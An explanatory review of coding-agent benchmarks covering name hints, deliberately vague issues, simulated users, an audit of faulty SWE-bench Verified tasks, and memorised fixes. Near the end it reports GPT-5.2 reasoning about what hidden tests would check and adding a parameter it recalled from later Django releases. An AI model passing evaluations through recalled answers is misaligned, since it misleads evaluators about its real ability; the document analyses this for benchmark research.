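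The researchers argue that every name the rule selects is necessary, because the developer chose it freely but the test requires it, so an agent that writes the right function under another name will fail. This is true of `get_annotation`, but other selected names may already appear in the task text or be obvious from the project's conventions. Without any hint, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 38 of 68 Pro tasks that had at least one selected name. It must have worked out the names in those 38 tasks, unless it remembered them from training. Still, disclosing an obvious name does little harm, so this is a minor flaw.

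They also argue that the selected names are sufficient, because a name that never crosses between code and tests can't affect a test's result. An agent can give an internal helper function any name, for example. This argument is nearly right as far as names go, but Python tests sometimes replace part of a program with a stand-in, and they may refer to that part by writing its name inside a text string. A rule that looks only at names in the code itself could miss such a name.

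The bigger gap is that tests also check things other than names. OpenAI's scikit-learn example would stay unfair under DefUse, because the missing information is the wording of a warning. So would sympy's `nthroot_mod` task, where the tests check behaviour from two other issue reports. The IBM researchers write that DefUse discloses "the full interface contract and nothing else", but it only removes the need to guess names. Pro's requirements section exists to deal with the other unstated requirements.

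### Whether extra names help

The researchers compared the selection rules on 131 Python tasks from Pro. For each selected name, the hint also gave its location and how to call it. For the last row of the table, they imitated Pro's approach by disclosing every name that differs between the old and new code. Scale's writers chose names by hand, so its released tasks may reveal fewer.

| Selection rule | Names per task | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
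|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0 | 58.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Doc2Feat-bench | 4.8 | 70.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| FEA-Bench | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Imitation of Pro | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

Luna solved only four more of the 131 tasks when given 17.2 names per task instead of the 1.2 that DefUse selects. This is consistent with DefUse disclosing nearly every name that a strong model needs.

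DeepSeek solved 12 more tasks with the longest list than with DefUse, and MiniMax solved nine more. If the sufficiency argument is right, these models didn't need the extra names to satisfy the tests, and the names helped by showing how the developers had organised the solution. A benchmark that reveals more of the solution would then make weaker models look closer to stronger ones. But the gains could instead mean that DefUse missed some names that the tests require.

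### How much to say about each name

Benchmark designers also have to decide how much to disclose about each name. The IBM researchers recommend a level of detail they call Declaration, roughly what a programmer could read from the line that introduces a function. It includes the name, whether it refers to a function, class, variable or file, where it belongs, whether that file is new, and what inputs a function takes.

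Their example is a Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers automatically. The task is to add a function that picks a suitable locale, the setting that determines a system's language and formats. The Declaration hint gives the function's signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, and its location, the new file `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`, but the agent has to work out the rest.

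The fullest version of the hint is 13 times as long. It also gives the shell command to run (`locale -a`), the locales to prefer and the exception to raise if something goes wrong. Whether these details are spoilers depends on the tests. If the tests check for a particular exception, the agent needs to know which one. If they accept any way of finding the available locales, naming the command does part of the agent's work for it.

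Even the short hint reveals, through the input `preferences=None`, that callers can supply their own list of locales, and, through the path, that the developers put the function in its own file. But the tests have to import and call the function, so a fair hint probably couldn't omit these details unless the tests changed.

The researchers tested five kinds of hint on the 68 Pro tasks where DefUse had selected at least one name:

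| Hint | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Names only | 54.4% | 22.1% | 10.3% |
| Declaration | 73.5% | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Declaration and a one-sentence description | 66.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| The same, with a paragraph on behaviour | 57.4% | 27.9% | 23.5% |

Declaration improved all three models' scores, Luna's by 17.6 percentage points. Names alone did not help Luna, perhaps because a test still fails to import a correctly named function if the function is in the wrong file. On the three other Python benchmarks in the study, Declaration changed no model's result by more than two tasks, so most of the evidence for it comes from Pro. On a set of 29 Java tasks, DeepSeek went from solving five to solving ten.

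### One run per setting

Because of their budget, the researchers ran each model only once per task and setting, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. They did run Luna twice without hints on the same 131 Pro tasks, as the baseline for two separate comparisons. It solved 77 tasks the first time and 85 the second. With Declaration hints for the names DefUse selects, it solved 91, a gain of 14 or 6 tasks depending on the baseline.

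Oddly, Luna solved 50 of the 68 tasks with Declaration but only 39 when the hint included descriptions as well, even though this removed no information. Longer hints may distract the model, or the score of 50 may have been lucky.

DeepSeek's results vary even more. In a separate experiment on the same 68 tasks, the researchers added both kinds of description to Declaration, and DeepSeek's score rose from 29.4% to 72.1%. But in the table above, DeepSeek scored only 27.9% with nearly the same content. The researchers laid out the two hints differently and warn against comparing them directly. If layout alone can raise the number of solved tasks from 19 to 49, it matters more than anything else they tested. Khatib and colleagues' finding about section headings makes a large layout effect plausible, but without repeated runs, the 72.1% is weak evidence of how much descriptions help.

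### Guesswork or giveaway

Even a reliable increase in score would not show why a hint helped. Suppose a model fails 20 out of 100 tasks, ten because it chose different names from the developers and ten because it couldn't work out how to solve the problem. A hint that gives the names could raise its score from 80 to 90, and so could a hint that explains how to solve the other ten tasks. The first hint stops the benchmark from rejecting correct work, but the second removes some of the problem-solving that the benchmark was meant to test.

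The IBM researchers tried to separate the two by having GPT 5.6 Luna rate 160 names and the information attached to them. On separate scales, the model rated how hard the information would be to obtain without the solution (from 0 to 3), how much of the solution it revealed, and how far it directed the agent's actions.

| Information | Hard to obtain | Reveals the solution | Directs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
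| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One-sentence description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Paragraph on behaviour | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 |

By these ratings, the paragraphs contain about as much hard-to-obtain information as the names do, and reveal far more of the solution. But the zeros for names, paths and signatures arise because the researchers instructed the model not to count them as leakage. Under that rule, the names of three functions that divide up the Open Library feature would count as revealing nothing about its design.

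The description ratings are also less reliable. Luna rated everything three times, and its three ratings agreed for 94% of signatures but only about 42% of descriptions.

The ratings also don't apply directly to Pro's own text, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions after seeing the gold patch, imitating Scale's writers. The researchers compared its requirements with the originals using a language model's measure of similarity in meaning, and got 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. Two texts about the same function can score high on such a measure even if only one explains how to write it. Deng and colleagues say their requirements never contain implementation details, but the researchers didn't test this claim.

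A more direct check would be to leave out the hints and change the tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did for SWE-bench Verified. In the Ansible task, someone could take a patch written without hints, rename its function to `get_best_parsable_locale`, move it to the expected file and make it accept the expected inputs. If the patch then passed, the agent had already solved the problem, and the hint would only have saved it from guessing those details. If it still failed, either the agent had got the behaviour wrong or the tests were checking something else the agent hadn't been told about.

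## Testing agents on issues that are vague on purpose

OpenAI treated unclear issue reports as defects and filtered them out, while Scale AI added the missing information. Other researchers think benchmarks should include vague requests, because handling them is part of a developer's job.

There is a good case for testing agents on vague issues. Real requests leave things out, and developers cope by reading the code, asking questions and making sensible choices. A benchmark made up only of clear tasks can't show whether an agent does any of this. It also can't distinguish an agent that notices a gap from one that guesses, which matters a great deal to someone who waits hours and gets the wrong feature. Companies that train models to do well on such benchmarks may even teach them not to ask questions, since asking never improves their score.

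*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the AI training data company Snorkel AI, starts from a similar complaint, that people give agents the work of senior engineers but test them like junior ones.

The main objection is that a vague task may have no single correct answer. OpenAI's scikit-learn example allowed several reasonable responses to the ignored `copy` option. If the agent can't find out which one the project wants, a test that accepts only one partly measures luck, even if the vagueness is deliberate.

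One way to test agents on deliberately vague issues is to decide the right answer in advance and give it to someone the agent can ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) does this by having agents build software for simulated clients. GPT-6 Astra extracts a list of requirements from a real client's request and recorded conversations with freelancers. The agent sees only an incomplete request. The full list determines both what the simulated client says and what the tests check, so the right answer stays the same however the conversation goes. The other way is to let the agent choose and accept any reasonable solution, as *Senior SWE-Bench* tries to do.

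### A user who has the full report

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise the 500 issue reports in SWE-bench Verified. They told it to make the summaries "abstract enough that a code agent would not be able to solve" the issue. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One describes a method that fails on a certain kind of input while a similar method accepts it, without naming either method.

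GPT-4o also plays the user. It has the original report, the developers' comments and a list of the files to change. It may share only what is in this material, and must otherwise reply that it doesn't have the information. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing, the user named `Header.fromstring`.

The researchers compared three settings:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original report and the comments, and can't ask questions.
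- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary, and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and has to question the user, up to three times.

All six models did best in the full setting and worst in the hidden one. Asking questions raised the resolve rate by up to 74% compared with the hidden setting, a relative gain equivalent to going from 23% to 40%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the full setting, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

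The paper's resolve rates are less consistent. Sonnet 4's resolve rate with questions is 41.8% in one passage, but a breakdown elsewhere implies about 62%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the lower one would mean that Sonnet 4 solved fewer of the full reports than Sonnet 3.5 did. The same breakdown implies about 40% for Sonnet 3.5 and 5% for Llama.

These results show that models can use answers, but the researchers had forced them to ask questions. In a second experiment, each agent received either the original report or the summary and decided whether to ask. The table shows how often the agents asked under neutral instructions and under instructions that strongly encouraged questions.

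| Model | Neutral: vague issues | Neutral: clear issues | Encouraged: vague issues | Encouraged: clear issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models ever told clear issues from vague ones with more than 80% accuracy. Llama asked about nearly every issue when encouraged to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, so for the first experiment the researchers had to add a phase in which it could produce only questions. They describe it as rigidly following a routine for SWE-bench tasks, which is consistent with the worry that benchmarks discourage models from asking questions.

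### How real vagueness differs

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared their summaries with reports that OpenAI's reviewers had found underspecified. The real reports contained more code, error messages, steps to reproduce, links and unfinished thoughts, but some were as bare as the summaries. For example, one sympy request contains little more than a statement that a certain kind of function needs ASCII printing.

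This difference probably makes gaps too easy for agents to notice in the test. A two-sentence summary with no names in it is obviously incomplete. The scikit-learn report looks complete because it names the method and the option and links to the relevant lines, but it lacks a decision about what to do.

The measured benefit of asking is probably too large as well. The simulated user always has the information that GPT-4o cut out, because the original reporter had written it down. Many real issue reports lack information that the reporter never had. The scikit-learn user, for instance, couldn't have told an agent that the developers would deprecate the option.

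The researchers left naturally vague reports out of the experiment because no verified complete versions of them exist. Without one, they couldn't tell whether a better score came from filling in the missing information or from something else. The reason is sound, but the exclusion means that the 74% figure applies to artificial gaps.

### Removing one detail at a time

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI made smaller cuts to complete tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. A language model divided each task text into pieces of information and rated how badly an agent needed each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces, giving priority to those that were important and hard to guess.

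Agents then attempt the shortened task several times, and the results determine its label:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** some attempts succeed, but the results vary.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeds, so the agents could work out the missing information.
- **New task:** every attempt fails in the same way, and a model judges that the agents correctly did what the new text asks.

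The last label exists because a deletion can change a request without making it unclear. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has done nothing wrong. Pu and colleagues discard these cases. Discarding them answers the objection about grading more directly than anything in *Ambig-SWE*, but it only covers cases where the agents all reach the same solution. If they choose different, equally reasonable solutions, the task counts as outcome-critical.

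For SWE-bench Pro, the researchers used 100 shortened versions of 75 tasks that each of their three reference models had solved at least once. About a third of the versions were benign. Each agent had three attempts, and a version counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Complete text | Shortened, nobody to ask | Shortened, user available | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
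| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that often asked questions, and it regained all the points it had lost. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when models had no one to ask, but being able to ask didn't improve its score. Sonnet 4.5 would score 10 points above GPT-5.2 on a benchmark without a user and 12 points below it on one with a user.

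A model that asks a lot may ask unnecessary questions, though. Across the three benchmarks, a model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. How much a model asks also depends partly on its instructions, which benchmark designers choose. On a benchmark of general tool use, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Its gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

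### Users who behave more like developers

The simulated users in these two studies answer promptly and correctly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people.

*TOM-SWE* (2025) also turns SWE-bench issues into vague instructions, but models its users on 453 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Each simulated user has a profile with its own communication style and coding preferences. The agent can ask questions and look through earlier sessions with the same user, which may already contain the answer.

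*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instructs one type of user to open with a brief, vague overview, keep replies short and avoid long rounds of questions. This user reveals missing requirements one at a time, and only once the agent has built something that makes them relevant. An agent that asks excellent questions at the start would do well in *Ambig-SWE* but might learn little from this user. It would have to show early versions and revise them.

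It is hard to say which kind of user is most realistic. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 sessions from software engineers using JetBrains programming tools. In the longer sessions, people mixed requests for code with questions, planning and review. Three public collections of sessions showed markedly different patterns, so Titov argues that a benchmark should state which kind of use it represents.

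King and Flanigan (2026) built a version of SWE-bench around dialogue with a simulated user and found that models that were better at coding were not always better at dialogue.

### Twenty-six colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026) puts agents into a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom has only part of the information. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real code repositories. An agent starts from a brief handoff note and has to piece the requirements together from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. Private tests then grade its code.

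The tasks are large. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade report on the benchmark, the note averages about 200 words, the requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues, and a typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code.

The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were far ahead of the rest. They passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only eight and seven of the 101 assignments, respectively. Cornelißen reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and so learned only about 2% of what they knew.

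On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague told it to wait.

Lei and colleagues then gave two models all the requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for each, but neither completed more assignments. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of tests when it had to find the requirements and about 21% when it already had them, so missing information explains a little under half of its failures. Similarly, in 56% of Opus 5.5's failed tests that could be linked to a requirement, the agent had known the requirement but had not implemented it properly.

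The low completion rates are thus poor evidence that agents can't clarify vague requests. The rates are low mostly because the assignments are large and every test must pass. Overly strict tests could also contribute, since just one can fail an assignment even if the agent knows all the requirements. The 16-point difference is a better measure of how much worse agents do when they have to ask.

GPT-5.6 Terra simulates the colleagues, and real colleagues might answer differently. Newer models may also be better at this sort of coordination. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates nine-hour days of office work with 15 colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 69.6% of the days entirely right. But the work is not software development, and 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%.

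### Accepting any reasonable solution

In *Senior SWE-Bench*, the agent has nobody to ask for clarification. The 100 tasks come from recent pull requests in 12 open-source projects, and their instructions read like messages from a colleague. One reports that a database backlog keeps growing until a restart, although everything else seems to work. The message is 549 characters long and contains no code, only a description of the problem, when it starts, and one rule the fix must follow. By comparison, Snorkel AI counts 6,008 characters in SWE-bench Pro's task about adding Google Books to Open Library.

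For bugs like this one, tests written in advance can work because they check what the program does from the outside. New features are harder to test this way. In one task, the agent has to make Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations, handle tasks with several steps. Harbor's developers made it look for a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. SWE-bench Pro would have given the agent the name. Snorkel instead writes the test after seeing which name the agent chose.

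An AI model called the validation agent adapts the tests to each submitted patch. It receives the patch and a set of recipes written by a human expert, which describe what to check without requiring particular names. One recipe for the Harbor task is to check that several steps run in order and that their scores combine correctly. The agent works out how the patch implements this and writes test scripts to match. A second model reviews the scripts and may send them back for revision. The final scripts then run like ordinary tests, with no model deciding whether they pass.

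Adaptable tests still need a standard for what counts as wrong. Snorkel AI allows tests for three kinds of requirement and leaves everything else to the agent. The three are behaviour that the instruction asks for, established codebase practices that affect how the program works, and general good practice with no defensible alternative. For example, a new feature should use the project's existing login system, and a request that could return 20 million items needs a limit even if nobody mentions one.

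This handles the scikit-learn problem better than a fixed test does, but it relies on the expert to recognise which choices are defensible. Developers disagree about that, as OpenAI's reviewers did when judging whether tests were too strict.

Snorkel AI runs the validation agent three times on the reference solution, which must always pass, and three times on an empty patch, which must always fail. These checks catch unreliable recipes, but they don't cover the most important case, a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference. The validation agent could misunderstand an unusual design and write a test that wrongly fails it, or write a test so lenient that a design that doesn't quite work passes.

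Opus 5.5 leads the benchmark's later leaderboard, with 61.8% of its attempts passing all the behavioural tests. The rate falls to 39.3% when a solution must also meet code quality standards. GPT-6 Astra is close behind, at 60% and 36.8%.

To check that the tasks were solvable, Snorkel also wrote a version of each with extra hints, and agents solved all but about five of these. This suggests that few tasks have broken tests or impossible goals. It doesn't show that the short instructions contain enough information, because hints would make an underspecified task solvable too. Since the agents have nobody to ask, their scores also can't show whether they would have noticed that something was missing.

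## The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified and the part played by memorised fixes

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, which they considered relatively low. They pointed out that the projects' maintainers had merged every fix and that three developers had screened every task in the 2024 review. The merges are weak support, because maintainers who merge a fix aren't checking whether a stranger could have written it from the issue report.

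Brand and Denain found 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 and judged 14 invalid. If the other unsolved tasks were similar, this suggested an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Assuming the same share of invalid tasks among those that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They meant this as an upper bound and judged strictly. For example, they rejected a task whose report mentions only negative hours while its tests also check negative minutes.

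By early 2026, scores were rising more slowly. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast episode with two OpenAI staff members, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 percentage points lower than Opus 4.5. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks explained the slowdown.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

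OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 |
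| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate would be too high for all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 failed. A test that rejects most correct fixes makes a model fail, so most tasks with such tests ended up in the sample. The other 362 tasks can't be impossible, because o3 solved them reliably.

The true number of faulty tasks could still be higher than 82. A model that has memorised a function name in training may pass an overly strict test every time, and the audit would then not have included that task. The audit would also have missed most tasks with low-coverage tests, because such tests make tasks easier. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI reviewers checked the whole benchmark and flagged 23% of its tasks as overly strict.

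Brand and Denain's estimate is lower mainly because they judged fewer of the hard tasks faulty. They found faults in 14 out of 40 tasks, or 35%, and must have applied that share to about 143 tasks to get 10% of the benchmark. That is close to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 35% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap with OpenAI's 59.4%, so OpenAI's engineers were either more thorough or stricter.

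Both are plausible. Six people are more likely than two to notice that a test imports a name nobody mentioned, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 15% of sound tasks, as in the earlier illustration, 62% of sound tasks would get at least one flag from a group of six. Much therefore depended on the second team. OpenAI also reports no review of tasks that o3 solved reliably. Such a review would have shown how often its engineers find fault with a task that works.

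Even allowing for some false alarms, the audit reflects badly on the 2024 review, in which any one of three reviewers could remove a task. If each reviewer had independently noticed 70% of real faults, only 2.7% of faulty tasks would have got through. For 82 to get through at that rate, the review would have needed to include over 3,000 faulty tasks, but it covered only 1,699 tasks in total. The reviewers must have noticed far fewer than 70% of the faults, or tended to miss the same ones.

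### A missing name and a missing algorithm

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551, the task whose issue report doesn't mention the function `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function on the same line as `get_visibility` and `infer_node`. If the import fails, every test in the file fails, including any for features that the patch never touched. To pass, a model has to put `get_annotation` in `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py` and make it behave as the tests expect.

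The sympy task, sympy-18199, leaves out much more than a name. The user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` doesn't return 0. This call looks for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. That remainder is 0 because 289 is a multiple of 17, so 0 is a correct answer. A programmer can add a check for this case in a couple of lines.

But the hidden tests also require the function to handle values of p that are not prime, which takes a different method. The equation x² = 1 (mod p) has at most two roots when p is prime, but it has four when p is 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). The usual approach is to factor p, solve the equation for each prime power and combine the results.

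### How a model can pass anyway

The 82 tasks cannot all be impossible, because then no model could score above 83.6%, and Anthropic reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. At that score, the model failed about 30 tasks in a typical run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

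The engineers may have been wrong about some of these tasks, and a good model may have guessed what the developers would do, but a model can also pass by remembering their fix. The tests for the Django task django-14725 use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task text doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noticed that the code was a development version of Django 4.1 and decided to add the parameter itself, remarking that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

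This is strong evidence of memorisation, because a developer reading the old repository could not know what a later version would contain. OpenAI traces the knowledge to Django's release notes, which anyone might include in training data because they help a model write Django code, so the evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was trained on SWE-bench itself.

To prevent contamination, OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords and that AI companies filter out training documents marked with canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that identify benchmark material. These measures could keep the benchmark's own files out of training, but `get_annotation` would still appear in later versions of pylint. To remove it, a company would have to exclude the project's code from the date of the fix onwards, along with much of what people wrote about it, and that would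 make the model worse at coding.

OpenAI concludes that models which saw a problem in training are more likely to solve it, since they know details that the issue text leaves out. The mechanism is convincing, but the published evidence is limited. OpenAI doesn't compare success rates on remembered and unremembered tasks, and one reasoning trace isn't enough to determine how many of GPT-5.2's 31 successes depended on memory.

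### Fifteen turns of questioning

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each turn, for instance by writing the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Where the evidence seemed strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

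In the best example, Gemini identified the problem in a Django task (usernames could end in a line break) from the task's ID alone and reproduced the fix, including the file and line numbers. Its training data almost certainly included the benchmark entry or the original pull request. But the fix only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places. A competent programmer would probably make that change after reading the issue report, so memory gives little advantage on this task.

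The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from astropy word for word, but the developers' fix was to delete them. The lines were in the old version of astropy that any agent receives with the task, and GPT-5's question had already mentioned stopping the behaviour they caused. Opus clearly remembered astropy's code, but it could have worked out most of what it said about the fix from the question.

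GPT-5.2 received part of a Django report about an unnecessary database query during login. OpenAI says the model produced the exact gold patch. The model reproduced the right condition, `if username is None or password is None`, but put the check too early. Django lets a site use another field, such as an email address, as the username, and the old code looks for that field a few lines down. GPT-5.2's version would stop before reaching those lines, so some valid logins would fail.

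The experiment shows that all three models had learned details of these projects during training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, or how often it happened, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks gave strong evidence. A model that reveals nothing in 15 turns may also remember more when given the actual code.

The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no complete gold patch. This shows that GPT-5 couldn't get a model to produce the answer to just any task. But the average gold patch in SWE-bench Pro is over 100 lines long, so reproducing a whole one from memory is also much harder.

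### Old issues and new ones

Comparing tasks that models probably saw in training with tasks they probably didn't is more informative. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) makes several such comparisons. In its main experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to name a file that the developers had changed. They were given only an issue report and the project's name, without the code or even a list of files.

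OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% correct on SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation of the tasks could explain this score, but so could familiarity with the projects, since people who know Django well could also say where it keeps its username rules. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including numpy and pandas. Because file paths and import statements in a task's text can give the answer away, they also scored the tasks without them separately. The table shows averages of the ten models' results.

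| Source of the tasks | All tasks | No paths or imports in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's 12 projects. The averages support the first conclusion much better than the second. If familiarity with the projects explained the high scores, models should also do well on newer issues from those projects, but they did no better on these than on issues from other projects. Scores were much higher on old issues than on newer ones, but only slightly higher on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, so the models don't seem to have memorised Verified's 500 tasks in particular.

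Newer issues may be harder to locate, since the obvious bugs in a mature project tend to be fixed first. The researchers compared codebase size and report length for some of their task sets, but not for these newer issues or the seven other projects. Memory may therefore not explain all of the drop of 17 to 20 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or symbols) matched the developers' version. Claude Opus 4 matched 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues. But a corrected function usually shares most of its text with the faulty one, and the Claude models' output on Verified was only a few percentage points closer to the corrected version than to the faulty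 one. Most of the overlap was therefore with code that an agent could normally read.

In the third, models saw only the code before a changed section and had to continue it. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These results are hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on newer issues. About a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines, and a model may sometimes get a line right without having seen it before.

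### Working out the details from conventions

Some of what looks like memory may be skill, because developers name things in predictable ways and a model that reads the surrounding code can imitate them. The name `get_annotation` follows the pattern of `get_visibility`, and OpenAI concedes that some models might create such a function on their own. In the IBM researchers' experiment, GPT 5.6 Luna solved over half of the tasks with hidden names in SWE-bench Pro, which seems less contaminated than SWE-bench Verified.

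Convention explains `edit_only` less well. Django's existing options for the same kind of form include `can_delete` and `can_order`, so a model following that pattern might have chosen `can_add`, which would have failed the tests. Convention also seems unlikely to lead a model fixing sympy's missing root to add support for composite moduli, though a thorough programmer might notice that limitation and remove it.

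Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect of familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the issue reports, renamed files and functions, reordered functions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program restored the original names in the agent's commands, so the hidden tests still worked.

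| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop in score isn't comparable with the others. Rewording the issue reports alone did not change the two GPT models' scores. Renaming alone lowered scores by six to seven percentage points.

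Renaming also makes code harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen it, because "ledger" is a misleading name for a database query. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. But if the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

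The falls also can't be attributed to memory of the fixes alone. More than 80% of the additional actions that GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek took in disguised projects went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. The disguise had stopped it from using its familiarity with Django's layout, which is useful in real work on Django. The disguise may also stop a model from guessing a hidden name by convention, because a new function named to fit the disguised code may not match the original tests.

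Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether models had memorised individual tasks. They gave each model a task's ID and a few pieces of its issue report, then revealed more pieces round by round while human experts checked its answers for details it hadn't been given. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised fixes, because the 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or the idea behind the fix, which it might have worked out.

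Models probably use both memory and convention, and none of these studies can show how many of the 82 faulty tasks a model passes because of each. A better test would use tasks with the same faults, built from fixes made after the model's training ended. If the model guessed the missing names correctly about as often, memory would explain little of its success on the original 82.

### Those who kept reporting the score

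OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. Anthropic continued to report Verified scores. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, also lists a Verified score of 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

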